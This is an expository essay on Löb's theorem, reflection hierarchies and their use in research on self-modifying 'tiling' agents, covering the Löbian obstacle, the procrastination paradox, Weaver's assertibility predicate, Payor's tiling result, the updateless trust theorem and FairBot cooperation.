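Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, but a system can still prove reflection for a weaker one. A reasoner can therefore keep all of Löb's assumptions and rely on proofs he hasn't seen, as long as they are in a weaker system than his own. Logicians have studied hierarchies of this kind since the 1930s. In 2013, researchers applied the idea to artificial agents that build their own successors, and found that each generation had to use a weaker system than the one before.

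### Why the trusted system must be weaker

All the systems in this section include PA. Let [S]φ be the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in S". A system T *trusts* S if T proves [S]φ → φ for every sentence φ.

If T trusts S, then T proves everything that S proves. If S proves φ, T can verify that proof line by line, which proves [S]φ, and then derive φ by reflection. S therefore can't be stronger than T. If the two had the same theorems, S would prove reflection for all its own proofs and so, by Löb's theorem, would prove every sentence. A consistent system can therefore trust only strictly weaker systems.

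The usual example of a stronger system is PA + Con(PA), which adds PA's consistency, ¬□⊥, to PA as an axiom. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove this axiom, by Gödel's second theorem. The new system proves reflection for PA, □φ → φ, when φ is a universal claim that one can test number by number, since PA's consistency is enough for those claims.

PA + Con(PA) does not trust PA completely. For example, it can't prove reflection for □⊥, the sentence "PA proves that zero equals one". Reflection for this sentence is □□⊥ → □⊥. Since PA + Con(PA) has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, if it proved the conditional it would also prove ¬□□⊥, "PA does not prove its own inconsistency". But PA proves its own inconsistency exactly when PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent, so ¬□□⊥ amounts to the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which that system can't prove.

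To trust PA completely, a reasoner must add every instance of □φ → φ to it. The enlarged system is sound if PA is, but relying on its proofs without seeing them requires a third system, and so on.

### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

Alan Turing asked in 1939 how far one can get by repeating such steps. In the simplest version, PA(0) is PA, and each later system adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. The axioms of all the finite stages together form a system PA(ω), adding the consistency of PA(ω) gives PA(ω+1), and so on. Here ω is the first infinite *ordinal*, a kind of number that extends counting beyond the whole numbers. Ordinals never form an infinite descending sequence.

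Turing found that for any true claim of the form "every number has P", where a computation can test P for each number, some system at stage ω+1 proves the claim. This does not get around Gödel's theorems, because the proof relies on a trick in how the pooled systems are listed. To state the consistency of the pooled system in arithmetic, one needs a program that lists the systems being pooled, and many programs list the same ones. At step n, Turing's program tests whether every number up to n has P. If they all do, it lists PA(n). If it finds an exception, it lists the stage-ω+1 system itself.

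Let U be the pooled system. The next stage, U + Con(U), proves by contradiction that every number has P. If some number lacked P, U would contain U + Con(U) and therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, U would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the added axiom Con(U).

If every number has P, the program lists PA(0), PA(1) and so on, and the system is as reliable as PA. But nobody can tell that the program does this without already knowing that every number has P, so the proof gives no new reason to believe the claim.

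Feferman showed in 1962 that adding uniform reflection at each step, instead of consistency, yields systems that prove every truth of arithmetic along a suitable path through the ordinals. The same difficulty remains, because no mechanical procedure finds the path. Someone who trusts PA can safely add reflection any finite number of times, but to go further they must also judge which programs really describe an ordinal.

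### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Feferman thought that someone who accepts a theory should also accept reflection for it. The argument is that such a person believes the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so they should believe that all the theorems are true. Philosophers call this idea implicit commitment. If it is right, each step up the hierarchy only makes explicit what the reasoner already accepted.

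Walter Dean objected in 2015 that the thesis would make some reasonable positions impossible to hold. For example, a finitist who doubts that PA's wider induction scheme makes sense may accept only primitive recursive arithmetic, which allows induction just for properties that a computation can test. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that uniform reflection for this weak system yields all of PA. For any particular number n, the weak system can prove in n steps that if zero has some property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then n has it. Uniform reflection turns these separate proofs into one statement about all numbers, which is induction. So if accepting the weak system committed the finitist to uniform reflection for it, he would also be committed to PA, which he rejects.

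Dean seems right that accepting a theory does not automatically commit someone to its soundness, since the argument for soundness uses a notion of truth and an induction over the length of proofs, which they may not accept. But the objection gives no reason to stop moving to stronger theories to someone who believes PA's axioms are true of the numbers, as most mathematicians do. An artificial agent whose program simply acts on PA's theorems does not have this further belief unless its designers supply it.

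A theory can sometimes include the commitment to its own truth, instead of leaving it to a stronger theory. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) proves that a theory is untrue if it asserts its own truth, names a specific program that lists its theorems, and contains some other mild axioms. The paper also constructs families of true theories that barely avoid this combination. In one family, each theory names the program of every theory but asserts the truth only of those below it. In another, each theory also asserts its own truth, but it names only the programs of the theories below it and states merely that a program for itself exists. A reasoner can thus have a kind of general self-trust if it doesn't know exactly which reasoner it is, but this is little use to an agent that can read and rewrite its own code.

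### GLP and the graded form of Löb's rule

The logic GLP, named after the logician Giorgi Japaridze, describes a whole hierarchy at once. It replaces the single □ of GL with operators [0], [1], [2] and so on, where [n]φ means that φ is provable at level n. Besides the tautologies, it has four kinds of axiom:

- distribution at each level, [n](φ → ψ) → ([n]φ → [n]ψ);
- Löb's axiom at each level, [n]([n]φ → φ) → [n]φ;
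- [n]φ → [n+1]φ, so that each level proves whatever the level below proves;
- ¬[n]φ → [n+1]¬[n]φ, so that if a level does not prove φ, the next level proves that it doesn't.

The rules are modus ponens and necessitation for [0], which the third axiom extends to the other levels.

In one arithmetical reading, level 0 is PA. Level 1 adds the statement "every number has F" whenever PA proves F for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If PA does not prove φ, it still proves of each number that it doesn't code a proof of φ, so level 1 includes the statement that no number codes one. Later levels repeat the step. No program can list the theorems of level 1, because it would have to confirm infinitely many proofs before adding one axiom, so level 1 and the later levels are much stronger than PA + Con(PA).

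Level 1 trusts level 0 for every φ, which one can show by cases:

- Suppose [0]φ. Then [1]φ, because level 1 includes level 0. The conditional [0]φ → φ follows from φ, so [1]([0]φ → φ).
- Suppose ¬[0]φ. Then [1]¬[0]φ, by the fourth axiom. The conditional also follows from ¬[0]φ, because its antecedent is then false, so again [1]([0]φ → φ).

This is the argument by cases that PA could not complete about its own proofs. It works for any level paired with any lower level.

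Trust in a system at the same level or a higher one fails. Suppose that level m proves reflection for φ at level n, where n is at least as high as m.

| Line | GLP proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [m]φ → [n]φ | higher levels include lower ones |
| 2 | [m]([m]φ → [n]φ) | necessitation, from 1 |
| 3 | [m]([n]φ → φ) → [m]([m]φ → φ) | distribution, from 2 |
| 4 | [m]([m]φ → φ) → [m]φ | Löb's axiom |
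| 5 | [m]([n]φ → φ) → [m]φ | logic, from 3 and 4 |

By line 5, level m proves reflection for φ at its own level or a higher one only if it already proves φ. Löb's rule is the case where m = n. The derivation depends on line 2, where level m proves that level n includes level m. Some of the constructions below achieve more than expected because they keep a theory from proving the corresponding inclusion.

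The diagrams of worlds that worked for GL don't work for GLP. Suppose a world w has a level-1 arrow to v. By the third axiom, w also has a level-0 arrow to v. By the fourth, v has a level-0 arrow to every world that w has one to, including v itself. But Löb's axiom rules out arrows from a world to itself, so a diagram that satisfies all the axioms can't have any level-1 arrows.

### Agents that build their successors

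Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this logic to an agent that can rewrite its own program or build another agent. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor much like itself, with the same goals, which would in turn approve another, and so on. They called this *tiling*, after the way a tile repeats across a floor.

Researchers used proofs because small risks add up. If every rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance of corruption over a thousand rewrites would be about 63%. A proof has no separate chance of failure at each step, provided that its axioms are true.

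In a simplified version of their model, the agent has a goal G and a theory T. It takes an action a only if it has found a T-proof of a → G, "if I do a, the goal is achieved". Suppose the action in question is building a child that has the same goal, the same theory and the same rule. The parent has to prove that building this child achieves G, and the natural argument has four steps:

1. The child will do an action b only if it has a T-proof of b → G. The parent can establish this by reading the child's code.
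2. So if the child does b, then □(b → G).
3. So if the child does b, then b → G.
4. The child does b, so G.

The step from 2 to 3 is reflection for b → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only if T already proves b → G. The parent would therefore need to prove in advance that every action open to the child achieves the goal, which would make the child's own checking pointless. The parent's inability to prove the child reliable, even when the child is just as reliable as the parent, is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

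*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version with expected utility. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and takes a different action only if it has proved that action to be at least as good. If the agent's theory could prove that whatever it proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, and the agent would accept any action.

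The parent could avoid the obstacle by working out exactly what the child will do and checking those actions itself. But then the child could never be more capable than the parent, since the parent would have done all the child's thinking beforehand. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to rely on general facts about how the child chooses. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

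Even an agent that never rewrites itself faces the obstacle, because leaving its code alone means handing the next decision to an identical successor. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The machine can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent successor could prove any action acceptable, and might pick the best one by luck. The machine therefore can't prove that a proposed change is strictly better than carrying on as before.

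In the discussion of the tiling paper, one critic doubted that the work bears on real AI, since people could model a self-improving system in countless other ways. Yudkowsky agreed that the model is far from how a realistic AI would work. He argued that a formal model lets researchers say exactly what goes wrong, and that anyone who can't solve the simple case is unlikely to solve the realistic one. This is a good reason to study the obstacle, but it doesn't show that agents that don't act on proofs will face it.

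### A hierarchy that runs out

The simplest remedy is to give each child a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent with T₇ can approve a child with T₆, because the reflection axioms in T₇ let it rely on T₆'s proofs. That child can approve one with T₅, and so on, but after seven rewrites the agent has only T₀ and can't approve another child by this argument.

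Starting at a higher level only delays the end. An agent that began at level one million and made a decision every millisecond would reach the bottom in about seventeen minutes, because each decision to carry on uses up a level. An agent could instead start at level ω, with a theory that trusts every Tₙ with a finite index, but its first child would have to take a particular finite level, and the countdown would begin from there. Larger ordinals don't avoid the problem, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

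The successors also lose mathematical strength. If PA is at the bottom of the hierarchy, the *hydra game* gives an example. A player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows back copies of the part around each cut, more of them at every turn. The player always wins eventually, however badly he plays. PA proves this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights together. A theory with uniform reflection for PA proves it for all heights, because it can infer the general statement from PA's proofs for each height. A parent with that theory can therefore prove a theorem that a child with PA can't.

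If the weakest system is ZFC, even the last agent can prove nearly all of ordinary mathematics, and the lost theorems are far from anything an engineer would need. The limit on the number of rewrites is the more serious problem.

### The procrastination paradox

One might suspect that Löb's theorem is a technicality here and that a sensible agent would just trust its successors. Fallenstein and Soares reply with an agent that wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice with the same code at the next step. It trusts its own proofs, and it reasons:

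*Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step, either I will press the button or I will have proved that someone presses it even if I don't. Whatever I prove is true. Either way someone presses the button, so I can do nothing now.*

The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. The argument needs very little logic and only requires the agent to accept that what its successor proves is true.

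An agent that uses ZFC can't take that step, so it finds no justification for waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. Any way of removing the obstacle must therefore avoid reintroducing the paradox.

The paradox can arise even when each agent trusts only the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless chain in which T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on. The obvious construction, in which each Tₙ is PA plus reflection for Tₙ₊₁, fails because T₀ can prove that raising every index in a T₀-proof by one turns it into a T₁-proof. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it then trusts itself and is inconsistent. This is another case of the graded form of Löb's rule, because T₀ has proved that T₁ is at least as strong as T₀.

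To stop this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff added a condition to the axiom. The axiom of Tₙ is now only that *if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC*, then [Tₙ₊₁]φ → φ. For any particular n, PA can check by calculation that n codes no such proof, so Tₙ still trusts Tₙ₊₁. Raising the indices would require the condition to hold for every n at once. That is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, which T₀ doesn't prove. The chain is consistent if ZFC is.

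The theories in the chain are nevertheless unsound. Suppose the agent at step n uses theory Tₙ to search for a Tₙ-proof that a later agent presses a button. If it finds one within a set time, it does nothing, and otherwise it presses the button. Tₙ can prove that the next agent either presses the button or finds a Tₙ₊₁-proof that a later agent does. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, it follows in both cases that someone presses the button after step n. If the time limits are long enough, every agent finds this proof and does nothing, so each theory proves the false statement that someone will press the button.

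Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved a general theorem, reported in *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013), that if each theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. The proof assumes that arithmetic can define the series, which it can if a program lists the theories. In such a model someone presses the button, but at a "time" greater than every ordinary number. In the guarded chain, T₀ also proves that the guard fails somewhere, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent.

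A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that the paradox is a problem to solve. The commenter argues that the agent's reasoning is invalid because it shows that each agent passes on the task of pressing a button, but not that the passing ever stops. In a finite universe, or with any order of successors that must end, some agent would press the button. This diagnosis is correct, but an order of successors that must end is a descending hierarchy, which again limits how many times the agents can rewrite themselves.

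### Endless chains with limited trust

The paradox involves an *existential* goal, that someone presses the button at some time. Goals such as "never destroy the world" are *universal*, and if one fails, it fails at a definite time. Trust that covers only universal claims can continue indefinitely.

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) gets this by weakening the guarded axiom. Each Tₙ is PA plus the statement that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Since PA can check the guard for each n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This is enough for Tₙ to prove reflection for Tₙ₊₁ on universal claims, as with PA + Con(PA).

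The proof that the chain is consistent starts by supposing, within ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that codes a contradiction. The guard fails at n, so Tₙ proves no more than PA. The theory before it is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), the one before that adds the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it is, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which would make ZFC inconsistent too. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ and all the later theories are as well. Their extra axioms are then true, so all the theories are sound.

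Each theory in this chain must be strictly weaker than the one before, but the loss hardly matters. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and since ordinals can't decrease forever, all the theories from some point on have the same one. An agent can therefore approve successors indefinitely without exhausting its strength by this measure. It also can't infer that someone will press the button from a successor's proof, so it has no reason to wait.

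Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that add up utility over time, if the agents *discount* the future so that later steps count for less and less. At any moment, one can add the utility an action has produced so far to the most that could still come, and compare the sum with the utility the default action has produced so far. The action is at least as good overall if and only if the sum is never smaller. Each comparison is a finite calculation when the utilities and discount factors are computable, so the claim that the action is at least as good is universal, and the chain can handle it. The method doesn't work for agents that value all future times equally.

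Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other device, *parametric polymorphism*, lets parent and child share a single theory. The theory has an extra symbol κ for a whole number, but its axioms don't settle which number. In place of reflection it has

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ*),

where φ* is φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose the agents' rule is to act only if they can prove that the action is safe for the next κ steps. When the child proves this of an action, the parent can conclude, if κ is above zero, that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the child takes one step. If that step is safe, the whole plan is safe for κ steps, which is what the parent's rule requires. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. The child can approve its own child in the same way, and no level is lost.

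The theory is sound whatever number κ is, provided the rest of its axioms are true. When κ is 0, the new axiom holds trivially. Suppose the theory is true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. If the theory proves φ, then φ is true of n, and φ* makes the same statement about κ − 1, which is n. So the axiom also holds when κ is n + 1. Löb's theorem causes no problem because the theory can't prove that κ is above zero, and so can't derive unconditional reflection.

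The button problem does not arise if the goal is that someone press the button within κ steps. If κ is 0, the agent can meet that goal only by pressing at once, so the theory can't prove that waiting achieves it.

An outside observer can see that κ could be any number, so the agents are safe for as long as one likes. It is harder to say what the agent itself believes, or why it should care about safety for a number of steps it knows nothing about. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present their constructions as technical workarounds for the obstacle that only partly address the underlying puzzles.

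More recent work has moved away from agents that act on proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility, and prove that several kinds have no incentive to modify themselves. One of their results assumes that if a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each action in it at least as highly as its own choice. They are dissatisfied with this result because nearly all the trust comes from that assumption, which they call bold and unjustifiable, rather than from how the agent makes decisions.

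## The view that an agent can act on its proofs without proving itself sound

An agent's trust in proofs it hasn't seen could lie in its rule for acting on them, without a proof that they are reliable. When the engineer from earlier sets the bridge's gates to open automatically on the computer's result, for example, the wiring contains no theorem about the computer's reliability. The hierarchy of systems is instead based on the assumption that an agent must prove such proofs reliable before relying on them. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* similarly describes trust between logical agents as the ability to prove formally that a later agent's conclusions will be true. The dispute is over how much a rule for acting on proofs can achieve, and whether an agent that follows such a rule can also approve of a successor that does.

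### Four situations in which an agent can't act

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that reasons in a system S containing PA. It may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. In each of these situations it has not proved A, though anyone who trusts S would go ahead:

- An assistant that also reasons in S reports a proof of A, from which the machine can infer only □A.
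- The machine proves □A by a short argument, but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.
- A says that every number has some property, and the machine has proved that, for each number n, S proves that n has it.
- The machine has proved "A or □A".

An obvious repair is to let □A license any action that A licenses. This is enough when the machine has proved □A, but not in the last two situations.

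No consistent system S of this kind can infer "every n has P" whenever it proves "for every n, S proves that n has P". Let P be the property of not coding an S-proof of 0 = 1. If n has P, a calculation in S confirms it, and if n lacks P, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that n has P. S can carry out this argument, so the inference would let it prove its own consistency.

Ignoring the boxes altogether is worse. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which means that PA is inconsistent.

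### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's remedy adds a predicate for *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which in mathematics means a conclusive argument of any kind, not necessarily a formal proof in S. Wφ means "φ is assertible" (W for "warranted"). The axioms let W pass through "and", "or" and "every number", and they include a version of distribution and *capture*, φ → Wφ. The corresponding principle for provability fails, as Gödel's G shows. Weaver defends capture by arguing that we can require every justification to be recognizable as one, so that a justification for φ also yields one for Wφ.

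Weaver leaves out *release*, Wφ → φ, because adopting it would mean accepting all justifications as sound at once, including those that rely on release. Release would also make the system inconsistent by Montague's theorem, since capture includes necessitation.

Weaver also has to give up the law "φ or not φ" for sentences that contain W. Otherwise one could take a sentence L equivalent to ¬WL and argue by cases from "WL or ¬WL" to W⊥, the statement that an absurdity is assertible.

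Weaver keeps the law of excluded middle for purely arithmetical sentences, and capture then implies that for every such sentence, either it or its negation is assertible. This is surprising if W expresses justification, because in arithmetic it behaves more like truth. A reader who doubts that every arithmetical question has a justified answer may therefore doubt that W means what Weaver says.

### What the system proves and the box rule

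Let S⁺ be S with the predicate W, its axioms and one further axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. Weaver's main theorem is that S⁺ proves a single sentence about itself:

*Every sentence that S⁺ proves is assertible.*

The argument goes through a proof line by line. The further axiom makes the other axioms assertible, capture makes the further axiom itself assertible, and modus ponens preserves assertibility. S⁺ therefore proves □φ → Wφ for every φ, where □ now means provability in S⁺. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each n, it proves that S⁺ proves that n codes no proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements about n is then assertible, and so is the general statement that no n codes such a proof.

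Löb's theorem still applies to S⁺, so if S⁺ is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency or soundness. Its self-trust extends to Wφ, but no axiom lets it infer φ from Wφ.

The agent makes the last step when it acts. Weaver's *box rule* says that whenever φ licenses an action, Wφ licenses it too. This covers all four situations:

| The machine has proved | It can infer |
|---|---|
| □A | WA |
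| for every n, □A(n) | for every n, WA(n), and so W(for every n, A(n)) |
| A or □A | WA or WA, and so WA |

Weaver also proves, working outside S⁺, that the rule is safe for arithmetical claims. If S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, S⁺ proves neither A nor WA, nor WWA and so on. Consistency alone is not enough, because if S is PA with □⊥ added as an axiom, S⁺ proves W(0 = 1). WA then follows for every A, and the machine is allowed to do anything. The designer therefore still has to judge that S is sound, because the machine can't.

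The box rule deals with an assistant that supplies theorems, but letting a second agent act on its own judgement is harder. For that case, Weaver proposes an infinite sequence of constants with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Agent i acts if it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over. Relying on its successor's proof adds one W, so each agent's constant is one larger than its successor's. The ordinary natural numbers cannot descend forever like this, but every finite part of the sequence is consistent. Weaver admits that the solution has a nonstandard flavour and thinks this is probably unavoidable. It is unclear what meeting an agent's condition for acting guarantees, and the argument does not seem to prevent every agent from merely activating the next, as in the procrastination paradox.

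### Soundness as a belief about meaning

A more radical version of the view denies that there is any obstacle. The symbols of a formal system mean nothing until someone connects them with things in the world, and soundness is a claim about that connection. A chess program whose rules omit castling can make valid deductions and still reach false conclusions about real games, and no proof from its rules will reveal the omission. Anyone who applies a proof to the world therefore already relies on a belief in the system's soundness that is not one of its theorems. Because this belief is about the system rather than its user, it covers a successor's proofs as well as one's own. If experience provides evidence against the belief, the reasoner should revise the system or its interpretation.

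Critics reply that if this belief affects the agent's decisions, we can write it down. Let L be the agent's system and L′ be L plus the statement that L is sound. An agent that decides by L′ can rely on agents that use L. But its copy also decides by L′, and the agent has no belief that L′ is sound. Changing the belief to "L together with this very belief is sound" makes the system inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. If the belief doesn't affect decisions, the agent still refuses to build its copy.

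Defenders answer that the copy's further beliefs don't matter, and could even be inconsistent, as long as it provides valid L-proofs. Both agents can believe that L is sound if each accepts only L-proofs from the other. Defenders also argue that people trust their own reasoning, so a definition of trust that makes this impossible must be wrong.

This view seems right for an assistant that only reports theorems, but it doesn't explain how a parent could decide to build a child that acts. If the parent may build only what it has proved safe in L, a belief it holds outside L doesn't help. If the parent uses L′ to decide and the child uses only L, the child is weaker than the parent, as in the hierarchy. Further progress requires changing what the parent must prove.

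### A program that accepts its own copy

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) makes such a change in a toy problem. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but no chain of successors should reach a program that refuses chocolate. A program is *good* if it takes the chocolate and so does every program that can be reached from it by a finite chain of accepted successors. Equivalently, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

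The obvious design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if a theory T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, Bot is good, but T can't prove it. Bot's goodness amounts to this:

good(Bot) ↔ for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T refutes good(Y), so the condition for this Y is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, the consistency of T. A consistent T doesn't prove its own consistency, so Bot rejects its own copy.

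Payor then defines a new property, good*. A program X has it if X takes the chocolate and □good*(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts. The definition refers to itself only under a □, so the diagonal lemma provides such a property. All properties that satisfy the definition are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem, as a commenter noticed after worrying that programs using different ones would not trust each other.

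The new program, Bot*, accepts Y if T proves good*(Y). Its own case is now

good*(Bot*) ↔ for every Y, □good*(Y) → □good*(Y).

The right-hand side is trivially true, so T proves good*(Bot*), and Bot* accepts its copy.

Bot* only has to prove that its copy's successors will come with proofs, whereas Bot would have had to prove that they will be good. Someone outside who trusts T can infer from the proofs that the successors are good. Bot* takes the chocolate, and any successor it accepts provably has good*. If T is sound, that successor really has good*, so it takes the chocolate too, and the same reasoning applies to each later successor.

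Payor uses Löb's theorem to sketch a proof that Bot* accepts every program Bot accepts. Bot* also accepts Bot itself. The forum post from which Payor adapted the problem, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, uses a different test, in which a program needs a proof that its successor can't lose in fewer steps than the program itself can. A copy of the program passes immediately. As before, the argument that no chain of successors ever loses assumes that PA is sound.

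Payor calls the solution brittle. Consider a program that accepts Y if T proves that a proof of good*(Y) exists. If T is sound, this program is as safe as Bot*. To accept it, Bot* would need a proof that □□good*(Y) implies □good*(Y) for every Y. When Y refuses chocolate, this implication is □□⊥ → □⊥, which T proves only if it proves its own inconsistency. Bot* therefore doesn't trust T in general. It accepts its copy because the extra □ in the definition of good* matches the copy's search for proofs.

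The method also suits universal goals like this one, but not existential ones. Suppose the goal is that some program presses a button, and let good* mean "presses the button or hands over to a Y with □good*(Y)". A program P that always hands over to its own copy satisfies good*(P) ↔ □good*(P). This makes good*(P) a Henkin sentence, so T proves it, and P passes the test even though no program presses the button.

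### Trust as a lack of reasons to interfere

Demski has given up on the Löbian approach, explaining in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators* that results about probability seem strong enough and have less suspicious-looking solutions. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, says that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. This makes trust a matter of preference and doesn't require the agent to prove that its conclusions are true.

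These agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay, whereas an updateless agent pays anyway and has no reason to rewrite itself.

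The theorem is easy to prove for an updateless agent that chooses its whole plan in one calculation. If only outward behaviour affects the results, any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. But this agent never has to trust a later decision, because it makes all its decisions at once.

The more realistic agent chooses each response separately, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so the theorem needs assumptions that exclude these cases.

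Consider a robot that could rewire itself today so that it turns left at a junction tomorrow. The theorem says that it never strictly prefers the rewiring, under five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification:** rewiring changes one response to one other observation, and doesn't force further rewiring.
- **Fairness:** rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire, given that the robot will turn left anyway.
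- **Faith in joint argmax:** some combination of an action today and a response tomorrow has the highest expected utility. If the robot knows only that it will make tomorrow's response from that combination, whatever it is, it can still expect to do at least as well as the combination promises.
- **Coordination:** the robot is certain that the response that looks best on its own is also the one from the best combination.
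- **Knowledge of the procedure:** the robot is certain that it will choose the response with the highest expected utility.

By fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then turning left. This is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and a response tomorrow that involves no rewiring. By faith, the robot can expect at least as much from its best action today if tomorrow's response is the one from that combination. By coordination, that response is the one that looks best on its own, which the robot already knows it will choose. Some action without rewiring is therefore at least as good as rewiring. The argument satisfies the Vingean principle because the robot doesn't need to know which way it will turn. The theorem allows ties, so an indifferent robot might still rewire itself.

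Faith in joint argmax serves much of the purpose that reflection served for agents that act on proofs, because it guarantees that the robot's later choice will be as good as the robot calculates. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they think it almost violates the Vingean principle. The assumption suits a *logically omniscient* agent, which knows all the consequences of its beliefs and so can foresee the result of any calculation.

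*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* identifies where the proof relies on omniscience and tries to weaken that assumption. If the robot's expectations fall short of the faith assumption by at most ε, it prefers rewiring by at most ε, because the later steps don't magnify the error. The paper also argues that for certain learning agents the average shortfall tends to zero. The basic version of this argument also assumes that the robot's response to one observation gives it no information about its response to another, which is a strong assumption because all its responses come from the same program.

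## When a belief that makes itself true helps and when it harms

Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving that its own proofs are reliable in general, but it can also help the agent. Suppose a program turns on a lamp if PA proves that it will turn on the lamp, and otherwise leaves the lamp off. Let φ be the sentence "the program turns on the lamp". If PA proves φ, then φ is true, and PA can prove this from the program's code, so ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's rule, ⊢ φ, so the program turns on the lamp.

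Reflection holds for this sentence, though not in general, because the designer connected the lamp to the proof, much as Smullyan's patient could believe in his cure because the belief would make it work. A designer who wants a certain result can try to build agents for which proving the result brings it about. Such programs can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they won't, but the same mechanism can make an agent take five dollars when it could have had ten.

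### Two programs that cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get $1.

This reasoning is no longer conclusive if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. The simplest program that uses this ability, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two copies of it cooperate. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it defects against a program that does the same thing in slightly different code.

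Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of code with a proof about behaviour. Their program FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. (This FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it considers. Versions with a limited search need a bounded form of Löb's theorem.)

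Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though mutual defection also looks coherent when each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. As *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) points out, "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to its own provability. This is Henkin's question again, and Löb's answer was that such sentences are provable.

The result holds even if the two programs have different code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first".

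| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) | the two programs' code |
| 2 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | necessitation and distribution |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | logic, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A ∧ B | Löb's rule, from 3 |

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough arithmetic for the argument.

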